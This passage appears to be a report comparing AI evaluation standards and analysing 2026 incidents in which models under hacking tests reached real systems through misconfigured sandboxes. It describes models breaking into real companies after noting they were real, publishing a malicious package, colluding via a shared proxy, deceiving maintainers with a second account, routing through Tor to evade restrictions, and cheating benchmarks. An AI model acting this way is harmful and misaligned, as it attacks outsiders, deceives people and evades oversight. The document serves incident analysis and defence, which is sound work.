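The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At AAL-2, auditors would rerun some of the developer's tests, check whether the model they examined matched the one on sale, and look for sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms.

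Higher levels require broader audits because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. A developer may have a well-protected public product and a riskier internal model that the auditor was never shown. It may also change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so the conclusion no longer applies. The paper therefore proposes that audits state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions fail. This standard is more demanding than a certificate with a fixed expiry date, and it fits AI systems better.

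The paper asks for more on independence than Bak-Coleman finds in AEF-1. It recommends disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also calls for an accreditation programme for auditors and a body that could revoke accreditation, similar to the US regulator that oversees the auditors of listed companies. These were still recommendations in early 2026, so a developer could ask for an audit "at AAL-1" but had no list of accredited auditors to choose from.

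The AALs describe audits of the developer and do not set containment requirements for an evaluator's own sandbox. An audit at AAL-2 or above might still uncover a dangerous test environment, since auditors would see records of past incidents at AAL-2 and could examine anything that worried them at AAL-3. However, the auditor might be the organisation whose sandbox needs checking.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published a report on outside assessments in August 2025. It describes using them to confirm a developer's results, apply independent methods, or add expertise the developer lacks, in each case as a supplement to the developer's own testing. The report outlines practices among member companies "where appropriate", so it gives evaluators little basis for insisting on them.

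### STREAM and the published result

Even a competent and independent test is hard to use if the report doesn't explain how it worked. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology. The paper gives the example of a laboratory-protocol benchmark that OpenAI changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its o3 report. The change may have improved the test, but readers cannot interpret the score unless the report clearly explains what changed.

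STREAM has six groups of criteria:

- **Threat:** the ability and threat the test concerns, the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question with its answer.
- **Construction and scoring:** the number and type of questions, the origin of the marking criteria, quality checks, and details of the human or automatic markers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to draw out the model's ability.
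- **Performance:** representative scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other test conditions.
- **Comparison:** how people performed on the test and who they were, or why a human comparison was unsuitable and what replaced it.
- **Interpretation:** the conclusion and the evidence for it, what would have disproved it, predictions about near-term performance, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements.

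The performance criteria would be useful outside biology too. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, varied so widely depending on how cheating was treated that reporting only one would have misled readers. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, similarly recommends stating an evaluation's purpose and the kind of user it represents, since a test that imitates a typical user is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do.

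STREAM lets a developer omit from the public report details that could help someone build a weapon, as long as it gives them to an independent third party and publishes that party's statement. This is a sensible use of attestation, because readers learn that someone outside the company saw the omitted evidence.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported rather than how good the test is, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor benchmark. The criteria also leave out the test's network connections and any effects on outsiders, which matter more for an agent that can run commands than for a written biology quiz.

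### Secure access for evaluators

Developers often cite security as a reason to limit access. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, addressed this concern in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report supported by Google. The report drew on 39 experts and three workshops, with participants from AI developers, evaluators, governments and civil society. Its framework covers closed models and excludes access by government regulators and law enforcement.

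It sets out seven categories of risk from giving an outsider access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- compromised login credentials
- access that persists after it should have ended

A matrix rates these risks for six types of access, from asking the model ordinary questions to accessing its internals, training data and computing infrastructure. An evaluator that only sends questions to the model can therefore face lighter controls than one that can inspect its internal calculations. The controls may be technical, procedural or contractual, and the framework assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. They follow security principles such as giving people only the access they need and ending that access on time.

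This is a better basis for negotiation than a general refusal on security grounds, because an evaluator could ask which risk worries the developer and offer a control for it. But the seven categories concern people who steal, misuse or expose the model or its data. Hurel and colleagues do consider weaponisation of the model, which would hurt outsiders, as a possible outcome, but no category covers a model under test that attacks an outsider while the evaluator follows every access rule.

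### Guidance on sandboxes and cheating

AISI's sandboxing guidelines address that risk most directly. They divide isolation into tools, host and network, so an evaluator can choose the isolation that suits the task. The guidelines come with working software, which makes them easier to apply than a general instruction to "contain the model".

They are still guidance. No accreditation body checks whether an evaluator has chosen suitable isolation, and the evaluator still decides what network access to allow, as AISI's own open connection showed. A developer could have learned more about containment than from any of the organisational certificates by asking for the evaluator's choices under each heading and then paying someone to attack the sandbox before the test began.

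After finding in its old transcripts that models had passed tests by cheating, CAISI published advice in late 2025 on preventing more of it. CAISI recommends using AI models to review transcripts, since people cannot read them all and spot checks may miss rare behaviour. It first set its own reviewing models to flag too much, then had people check the results and refine the rules. It also combined the judgements of several reviewing models and gave them the intended solutions, which made unintended ones easier to recognise. CAISI does not give error rates for the final system, so another evaluator would need to measure its own.

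CAISI also closes loopholes in the tasks. Evaluators can remove leaked answers, stop agents from editing the files that determine their score, and add scoring checks that agents don't know about. Prompts should contain all the rules the evaluator means to enforce and no others. In its old prompt for a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, CAISI banned agents from looking up any further details of the vulnerability, though human researchers would normally download the program's source code. In the new prompt, CAISI allows that but bans published exploits, and warns that achieving the required effect by some other attack will count as failure. Transcript reviewers enforce the rules so that breaking them doesn't improve a model's score.

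CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline. In hacking evaluations, it lets agents install software packages and visit a list of approved websites, because it had seen agents make legitimate use of documentation and a public database of factored numbers. Inspect's software can enforce such a list at the network level.

These limits also reduce the number of outsiders an agent can reach, but do not remove the danger. The exception for software packages requires a route out of the sandbox, like the package proxy through which OpenAI's models escaped. CAISI recommends sharing transcripts, or at least test settings and review methods, so others can find errors. Its advice includes no procedure for warning an outsider whom an agent has attacked.

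### Five questions for each standard

The table compares the provisions described above. A dash means that none of them addresses the question.

| Standard or guidance | Independence | Competence | Reporting | Protection of the model | Protection of outsiders from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Partly: impartiality, but in-house laboratories qualify | Yes, for stated tests | Yes | Partly: confidentiality | — |
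| ISO/IEC 17020 | Yes for Type A; weaker for B and C | Yes, for stated inspections | Yes | Partly: confidentiality | Partly: safety instructions and cover for liabilities |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | — | Partly: management of AI | — | Partly: through risk management | Partly: impact assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Of the certifier only | Of the certifier only | Of the certification audit only | — | — |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | — | Partly: security management | — | Yes, within the certified scope | Indirectly: network controls |
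| SOC 2 | — | Partly: security controls | Of controls, not test results | Yes, for the systems examined | Indirectly: security controls |
| AEF-1 | Yes, with gaps | — | Partly: published checklist | — | — |
| AAL-1 to AAL-4 | Yes | Yes, but no accreditation yet | Yes | Yes: secure access | Indirectly: review of the developer's practices |
| STREAM | — | — | Yes, for chemistry and biology benchmarks | — | — |
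| AISI's sandboxing guidelines | — | — | — | — | Yes: limits on tools, host and network |
| Hurel and colleagues | — | — | — | Yes | — |
| CAISI | — | Partly: test methods | Partly: transcripts and settings | — | Partly: limited internet access |

The standards are weakest in the last column. Several could reduce the danger to outsiders indirectly, and ISO/IEC 17020 would at least require an inspection body to cover its liabilities. AISI's guidelines are the only entry mainly about keeping a model's actions inside the test, but no certificate or accreditation backed them. None of the provisions compared here requires an evaluator to tell an affected outsider what happened.

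A developer could have combined these texts by asking for ISO/IEC 17025 methods, a SOC 2 Type II report, AEF-1 disclosures and isolation modeled on AISI's. But it would still have had to specify for itself who checks the network before each run, who watches it, and who stops the test. Anthropic issued its own technical requirements in August 2026, after its models had reached real systems.

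## One misconfigured test environment and four developers, January to September 2026

Anthropic's models had reached those systems from test environments Irregular had built. OpenAI and Meta said in early August that their models had also broken into real systems during Irregular's tests, and Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had done the same. Irregular had about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, and investors had valued it at $450 million a year earlier.

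### The exercise and the open connection

All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The prompts told Anthropic's model, Claude, and OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but the machines they worked from could reach the internet. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew this at the time.

One of the exercises, which Irregular has described in detail, tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get sensitive data from a production database, one that a live business relies on. The model had to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. The name that Irregular's engineers invented for the company matched a real domain. The instructions gave the model this name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. In the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the simulation,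 but in a handful it targeted the real domain.

The coincidence of names did harm only because the test environment had an open connection. In two of Anthropic's cases, the connection was dangerous without any such coincidence.

### What the models reached

Anthropic has reported four incidents, which involved four models and seven runs.

In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and found the real company with the same name. It broke in, extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic described this in July as the most serious impact it had identified. In a September assessment, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, so the company may also have lost data. In all four runs, the model wrote in its reasoning at some point that the company was real but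 carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 reached outsiders' systems without any confusion over names, by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Through the scanner, the model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get into one of its databases. The model had no prior information that the company existed. PyPI's own security systems, not controls at Anthropic or Irregular, ended the spread by removing the package.

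An internal research model, unable to reach its intended target, scanned roughly 9,000 internet targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real. Anthropic counts one affected organisation. Scanning a system is much less serious than breaking into it, but the model still scanned thousands of systems whose owners had no part in the test.

Anthropic found the fourth case in August, having missed it in its first search of its transcripts. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others, but its preliminary view is that the case was no more severe. In July, Anthropic had traced the earliest known incidents to April. The January case means that an Irregular environment had an open connection at least six months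 before either company noticed.

OpenAI's case resembles the one with Opus 4.7. The fictional target shared its name with a real domain. A model used a basic vulnerability to break into that domain's website, and also found credentials and used them to operate the site. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had identified no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

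Meta at first said only that its model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* summarises the details Meta gave later. In early July, a pre-release version of Muse Spark 1.1 accessed information it should not have seen and altered the database behind a website. Meta's security staff went through over 10,000 records to trace what the model had done.

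Google's incidents happened in May. Gemini guessed a password and entered the systems of a company that shared the fictional target's name, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. It also searched the web for the name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories, and used them to enter more systems. Google says Gemini caused no harm and stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real (Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*). That may be true, but it is Google's own interpretation of its model's behaviour, and Anthropic had to withdraw a similarly reassuring interpretation of Claude's.

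Adding up the developers' figures could overstate the number of victims. Irregular says that different models targeted the same domain and that this one incident involved several of its customers. At least one outside organisation therefore seems to have been attacked by models from more than one developer. The developers have not named the organisations, so the public cannot work out the total.

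### How the news travelled

Irregular published its account on 14 August, and Anthropic disclosed its fourth case on 9 September. Both dates come from the timeline in Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), an article otherwise hostile to Irregular. The other dates come mainly from the companies' own statements.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
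| April | Earliest of the incidents that Anthropic reported in July |
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| Early July | Muse Spark 1.1 changes a website's database |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate incident, in which its models escaped a sandbox and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing its transcripts because of that disclosure, and stops its hacking evaluations |
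| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three affected organisations, reaching two |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its account |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January case |
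| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents |

The two organisations that Anthropic reached on 27 July had not detected the intrusions. Irregular's customers OpenAI and Meta also had to be told of their incidents. They heard from Irregular, which had heard from Anthropic four days after Anthropic stopped its own tests. Those four days included a weekend, and Anthropic needed some of that time to confirm its findings. But warning Irregular earlier to stop testing would have taken little effort, and other developers' models could have been running in the same environment.

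Google waited the longest to speak publicly. Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Google confirmed its incidents only after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

Irregular's statements obscured this gap. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August a spokesperson declined to say whether the flaw had affected other clients, because the investigation was continuing. A week later Irregular wrote that it had timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented publicly. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, but it could have respected that without implying that every affected customer had already spoken.

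### Where the accounts differ

The developers and Irregular agree that the models should not have had internet access in these tests. They differ over how it happened.

In a July post, Anthropic blamed "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but elsewhere in the post it described a misconfiguration. These words imply different faults. A misunderstanding means the two sides had different ideas of what they had agreed, so both may share the blame. A misconfiguration is an error by the party that operates the setting, and it can happen even when the agreement is clear.

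The developers have since settled on the second explanation. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that there had been a misconfiguration in a third-party environment. OpenAI had called it a misconfiguration from the start, and said the tests were meant to be isolated from the internet. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, was blunter, calling the cause "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

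Irregular's August account is less clear. The company said that internet access had been available unintentionally, but it also promised clearer documentation of each test's setup to prevent "future misunderstandings" and defended controlled internet access as sometimes necessary for realism. Realism may justify access in some tests, but not in one whose prompt said there was none. The practice may help explain the mistake, though, because an evaluator that allows internet access in some tests has to make sure it is blocked in the others.

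In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg at a conference in London that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had corrected the problem that day, EconoTimes reports. This is Irregular's clearest statement that the failed setting was its own. Lahav also cited time pressure, which is a plausible explanation for any single test because Irregular's typical turnaround is two to three days. It is less convincing for a series of incidents that ran from January to July, since somebody had half a year to notice the problem.

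The accounts also conflict over how many scenarios were involved. Irregular says the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and the later disclosures concerned the same issue. Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

The two companies may be describing different things. Irregular's account concentrates on the exercise with the unlucky name, which fits the Opus 4.7 runs, OpenAI's incident and at least one of Google's. The malicious package and the scan of 9,000 targets came from other exercises and had nothing to do with the name. All of these cases lacked isolation. Disabling one exercise and choosing names more carefully would not have prevented the malicious package or the scan. Irregular says it has also added containment controls and monitoring, which are closer to what was needed in Anthropic's cases.

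Irregular has repeatedly said that the incidents involved neither a sandbox escape nor "a sophisticated cyber action". The first claim is right, because the models used an open connection. The second is fair for the break-in at the website that shared the fictional company's name. Irregular says the site lacked several common security practices, though that doesn't make the break-in more acceptable to the victim. But Martin points out that the second claim is at odds with the "extensive lengths" to which Anthropic says Mythos 5 went to publish its package.

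### Who held each failed control

Irregular controlled the most important setting, which was whether the test environments were isolated. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if they had been isolated as intended. Several other controls could also have prevented or limited the harm, and the developers were in charge of some of them.

| Control | Who held it | What went wrong |
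|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anthropic, in its own tests | It denied that there was internet access and set no scope |
| Network rule | Irregular | Isolation was missing |
| Name check | Irregular | It missed a real domain |
| Check of the connection before a run | Irregular; a developer could also have asked for proof | Nobody found the open connection |
| Monitoring | Irregular for network traffic; both sides for transcripts | Nobody noticed for months |

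A sentence in a prompt cannot cut off a model's network access, and in these tests it probably made matters worse by giving the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in scope. Its later experiments partly support this for Opus 4.7, which attacked less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Irregular's instructions did give the target's internal addresses, but that did not forbid the model to look elsewhere.

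Irregular says it normally checks whether an invented name belongs to an existing company or website, but missed this one because the domain was not widely known. That is a weak excuse, since an obscure domain is as easy to look up as a famous one. Irregular now proposes rechecking names before every run, which would help with newer domains, but the first check also needed to be better.

The easiest missed precaution was probably to try reaching a public website from inside the environment before a run and confirm that the attempt failed. Irregular could have done this itself. Anthropic could not see every setting in Irregular's environment, but it could have asked for the result. Anthropic now says that carefully validating all internet connections before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

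In a hacking test that should have no internet access, any successful connection to a public address is a fault, whatever the model intended. A simple network alarm could have reported this without having to judge whether the model was attacking the right machine in the right way, which is hard for a program to do. According to Globes, experts interviewed by CNBC said monitoring could have detected the connection in time to stop the test. Anthropic's incident runs each lasted at least ten hours, so there was time to act.

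The developers had also run the models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. Evaluators have a good reason to switch safeguards off, but the developer is then responsible for asking what will contain the model instead. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised this with Meta in an August letter. Although Meta had blamed Irregular, the office questioned Meta's own containment, its real-time detection and its process for authorising reduced safeguards.

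Anthropic has said it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is a sensible way to plan them, since Anthropic can change its own practice without waiting for a supplier, but it is not a finding about fault. Lahav later attributed the network error to Irregular.

### How one supplier's fault reached several developers

Irregular gave several developers' models the same exercise. OpenAI says Irregular told it that other developers had related incidents from the same testing environment. A person familiar with the matter told Griffin and Metz that OpenAI's breach occurred in the same evaluation as Anthropic's.

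Reusing an exercise saves the expense of building a new one and lets developers compare two models more fairly, since both attempt the same task. But it also passes any mistake in the exercise on to every customer. Four developers might each have thought they had an independent outside check, while all of them relied on the isolation of one company's environments.

The fault was also hard for any one customer to notice. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. Not all of those runs were Irregular's, so the figure is not Irregular's failure rate, but it shows how rarely a developer would have found the problem in its own records. Irregular was better placed to connect a strange run of Claude in April with one of Gemini in May, because a developer could normally see only its own model's runs.

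Once Anthropic had found the open connection, Irregular could close it for all its customers, and it says it did so before Anthropic published. If either company had caught the January case at the time, it could have prevented all the later ones. The warning still had to go through Irregular, which had to work out who else the fault had affected and tell them. Irregular now wants clearer arrangements for organisations to share such information.

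A shared fault can distort test results as well as harm outsiders. In two of Anthropic's July incidents, the model had difficulty reaching its intended target. Anthropic later added an exercise with no solution in scope to its own tests, because it had never tested that situation. If other developers' models received a similarly broken exercise, they would have failed for reasons unrelated to their ability. Averaging several developers' scores would not remove the error, because the fault would lower all of them. In their July and August accounts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular do not say whether anyone corrected the affected scores.

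Developers cannot easily replace Irregular. Sundeep Bhimireddy, head of AI at the startup Von, told CNBC that Irregular, METR and Apollo Research are among the few organisations with the skills for security testing at the highest level (Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*). OpenAI and Anthropic have said they will keep working with Irregular. Hiring a second evaluator would reduce their dependence only if that evaluator built and checked its environment separately.

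Constantin argues that the incidents amount to one supplier problem and are weaker evidence about the models than four separate failures would be. This argument is persuasive about how the models got online but less so about what they did next, since some stopped when they recognised a real target and Opus 4.7 did not. Better supplier management also has to begin with the customers. Anthropic found the open connection only when it searched its old transcripts, and OpenAI and Meta learned of theirs from Irregular.

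## Failures in environments run by others, July and August 2026

Three other failures became public in July and August 2026, and replacing Irregular would not have prevented them. OpenAI ran one of the environments itself, the UK's AISI ran another, and Frontier Security, an American start-up, ran the third. Comparing these failures with the Irregular incidents helps separate the faults that come from outsourcing a test from those that can occur no matter who runs it.

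### OpenAI's package proxy and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a specified software flaw. The company tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent research model that it never meant to release, both with reduced safeguards. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, only access to JFrog's Artifactory, a package proxy that OpenAI hosted on its own machines.

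The agents got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code in Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents also used publicly exposed login details to enter accounts on four other services.

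JFrog's software contained the flaw, but only OpenAI could decide whether that software was a suitable barrier for a hacking test. A package proxy is mainly a convenient way to deliver software, and OpenAI was also relying on it to separate its models from the internet. OpenAI had also given many of its test and training jobs the same login. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that Artifactory doesn't keep the activity of different users separate. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found that they could exchange messages through it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

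OpenAI also had warnings that JFrog did not. In May, agents in training had used Artifactory to leave one another notes and then to reach the internet, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run but said there was no need to stop it. After Artifactory crashed on 4 July, they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the flaw they had found and reported it to JFrog. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day through a different flaw.

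Neither company knew about the other flaw, but OpenAI knew that agents in the same evaluation had just taken over the same component. That was reason enough not to resume the tests until a second barrier was in place. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its first public account, on 21 July, called the environment "highly isolated" and did not mention the takeover.

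ExploitGym's developers were also suppliers, and their tasks contributed to the trouble. They had warned that some of the tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, and METR points out that it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. Still, before setting persistent agents to work on the tasks for long periods, OpenAI could have checked which ones no model had solved.

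OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the solutions at Hugging Face, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. If the agents had submitted the flags, OpenAI might have recorded successes on tasks that nobody can solve.

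Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. When it announced the incident on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its connection to the breach on 20 July, while investigating an alert about agents' activity in its systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

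### AISI's open connection

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access while comparing two simulated networks, which it had seven models attack in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

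In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched the code-sharing site GitHub and chose a public project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task. The agent proposed a malicious change to the project, created a second account to endorse it and emailed the maintainers under invented names. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used the second account to back up the denial. Willison (2026) reproduces an outline of the run from the institute's technical report.

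A maintainer refused the change. A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly gained access to. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the attempts came close to succeeding, and that people's vigilance stopped them when no technical barrier would have.

AISI names several causes:

- **Persistence:** the agent kept looking for a way to complete a hard task, including ways that its operators had not intended.
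- **Misconfigured prompts:** in some runs the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope.
- **Internet access:** AISI had judged the risk of an open connection acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.
- **Missing instructions:** nobody had told the agents not to use the open internet in this way or to avoid manipulating people.
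- **Monitoring:** AISI had no system built to watch this evaluation as it ran.

Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, a summary of the technical report, adds that AISI had disabled some of the developers' safeguards.

The faulty prompts only partly explain the attacks. AISI says that in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. Better prompts might have made the attacks less likely, but the agents could not have carried them out without an internet connection. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and disabled filters attacked real targets. AISI says it had not expected behaviour this severe, but OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, four days before the first of these actions, was a warning.

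On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and the alert depended on the agent choosing such a conspicuous route.

A connection check would have exposed the fault at Irregular but not the problem at AISI, where the open connection was part of the plan. To catch the problem at AISI, someone would have had to question the plan.

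AISI's and OpenAI's agents also used what earlier agents had left behind. One of AISI's agents posted instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. At OpenAI, agents in a separate test on 19 July found key material from earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Evaluators usually count runs as independent attempts, but these runs could affect one another through shared systems. Resetting the sandbox after each run would not remove an account on a public website.

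### Kimi K3 and the list of permitted sites

The only known damage in Frontier Security's test was to the benchmark result. The company was testing Kimi K3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on a hacking benchmark in an environment it had built with AISI's Inspect software. The sandbox blocked most of the web but allowed access to a list of sites for fetching software packages. The list included GitHub, which also hosted the benchmark's official files. Kimi K3 found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the files and read the solution, as Paganini reports in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026).

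The files were public, so the model did not break into anything. But its correct answer was not evidence that it could have solved the task, and anyone relying on that answer could have overestimated the model's hacking ability. Paganini warns that other models may have used the same shortcut unnoticed, in which case published scores would partly reflect network settings. That is plausible, but he gives no examples.

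A list of permitted sites is a sensible precaution, and CAISI uses one in its own hacking evaluations. Frontier's mistake was to permit a site that held the answers. An evaluator therefore needs to check each permitted site for copies of the benchmark and for ways to attack outsiders. Delivering only approved packages would have avoided this problem, although OpenAI's experience shows that the delivery route also needs protection.

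Early coverage made AISI look at fault. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say* described the model as escaping an environment that AISI had developed. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users of Inspect must configure it themselves. AISI has the better argument, because it supplied the software and published guidance on using it, while Frontier ran the test with a list that was too broad. Frontier says it had not meant to give the model internet access, and on 8 August it clarified that access had been restricted.

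Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that Kimi K3 lacked guardrails that would have stopped this behaviour (The Star's *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026)). The test is weak evidence for that claim. Frontier itself expects other capable models to find the same kind of shortcut, and AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Unlike several American models, Kimi K3 also made no attempt to breach other companies' websites. Frontier sells model evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

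### The summer's cases compared

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against treating the incidents as one escape repeated several times. It cites the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which cautions that confusing the types of failure could lead organisations to the wrong remedy. For example, patching Artifactory would not have helped AISI, and a better prompt would not have removed the answers from a site that Kimi K3 could reach.

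Outsourcing caused some of the faults in the Irregular incidents. Anthropic wrote a prompt for an environment it did not control, one supplier's error affected several developers, and warnings had to pass from company to company. But information also failed to reach the right people within OpenAI. A team there had seen agents using the message board in May, yet in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise its significance. AISI ran its own environment and still gave some agents prompts that misled them about the task.

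| Case | Who ran the environment | Was internet access intended? | Which control failed | Who was harmed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | OpenAI, the developer | No, only software packages through a proxy | The proxy, and the response to earlier alerts | Hugging Face and users of other services | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI later identified its models |
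| Irregular's tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google | Irregular, a company | No | Network isolation | Several outside organisations | Anthropic, when it searched its transcripts |
| AISI's hacking test | AISI, a government institute | Yes | The decision to allow open access, some prompts, and monitoring | AISI found no real-world harm, but agents targeted real people | AISI's security staff; outsiders also spotted the malicious code |
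| Frontier's test of Kimi K3 | Frontier Security, a company | Only for software packages | The list of permitted sites | No known outsider; the result was invalid | Frontier Security |

In-house, commercial and government evaluators all ran environments that failed, so none of these arrangements guarantees safety. The table cannot show which is safest. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8 per cent of AISI's runs and roughly one in 23,500 runs in Anthropic's first review. However, AISI was running a few recent models on a hard task with internet access, while Anthropic's figure covers a much wider mix of tests. The table also omits any evaluator that missed a similar failure or kept it private.

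## How the failures were found and investigated

AISI's security staff caught its agents three days after the first attack. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the incidents it reported in July, and about seven months to find the one from January. Its evaluations gave it little reason to look sooner, because a run in which the model breaks into a third party's database ends with a score, as any other run does, and people can read only a fraction of the transcripts.

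To find such a run afterwards, a developer needs a complete list of the runs that could have gone wrong and a sign to search for. It also needs a reviewer that can tell an attack on a real system from thousands of permitted attacks on simulated ones. Anthropic's first search used an incomplete list.

### Anthropic's searches

On 23 July, Anthropic began its search with the hacking evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, 141,006 runs in all. It relied on AI agents for this because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. By the next day, it had identified the three incidents in its July report.

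But the search had missed a set of transcripts from environments that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found that they included the break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6. The omission resembles the original mistake because nobody had known which environments were online, and Anthropic needed to know that to choose what to search.

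Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. The search now covered training environments, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that a model launches to do part of its work.

| Stage | What Anthropic searched | What it looked for | What it found | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
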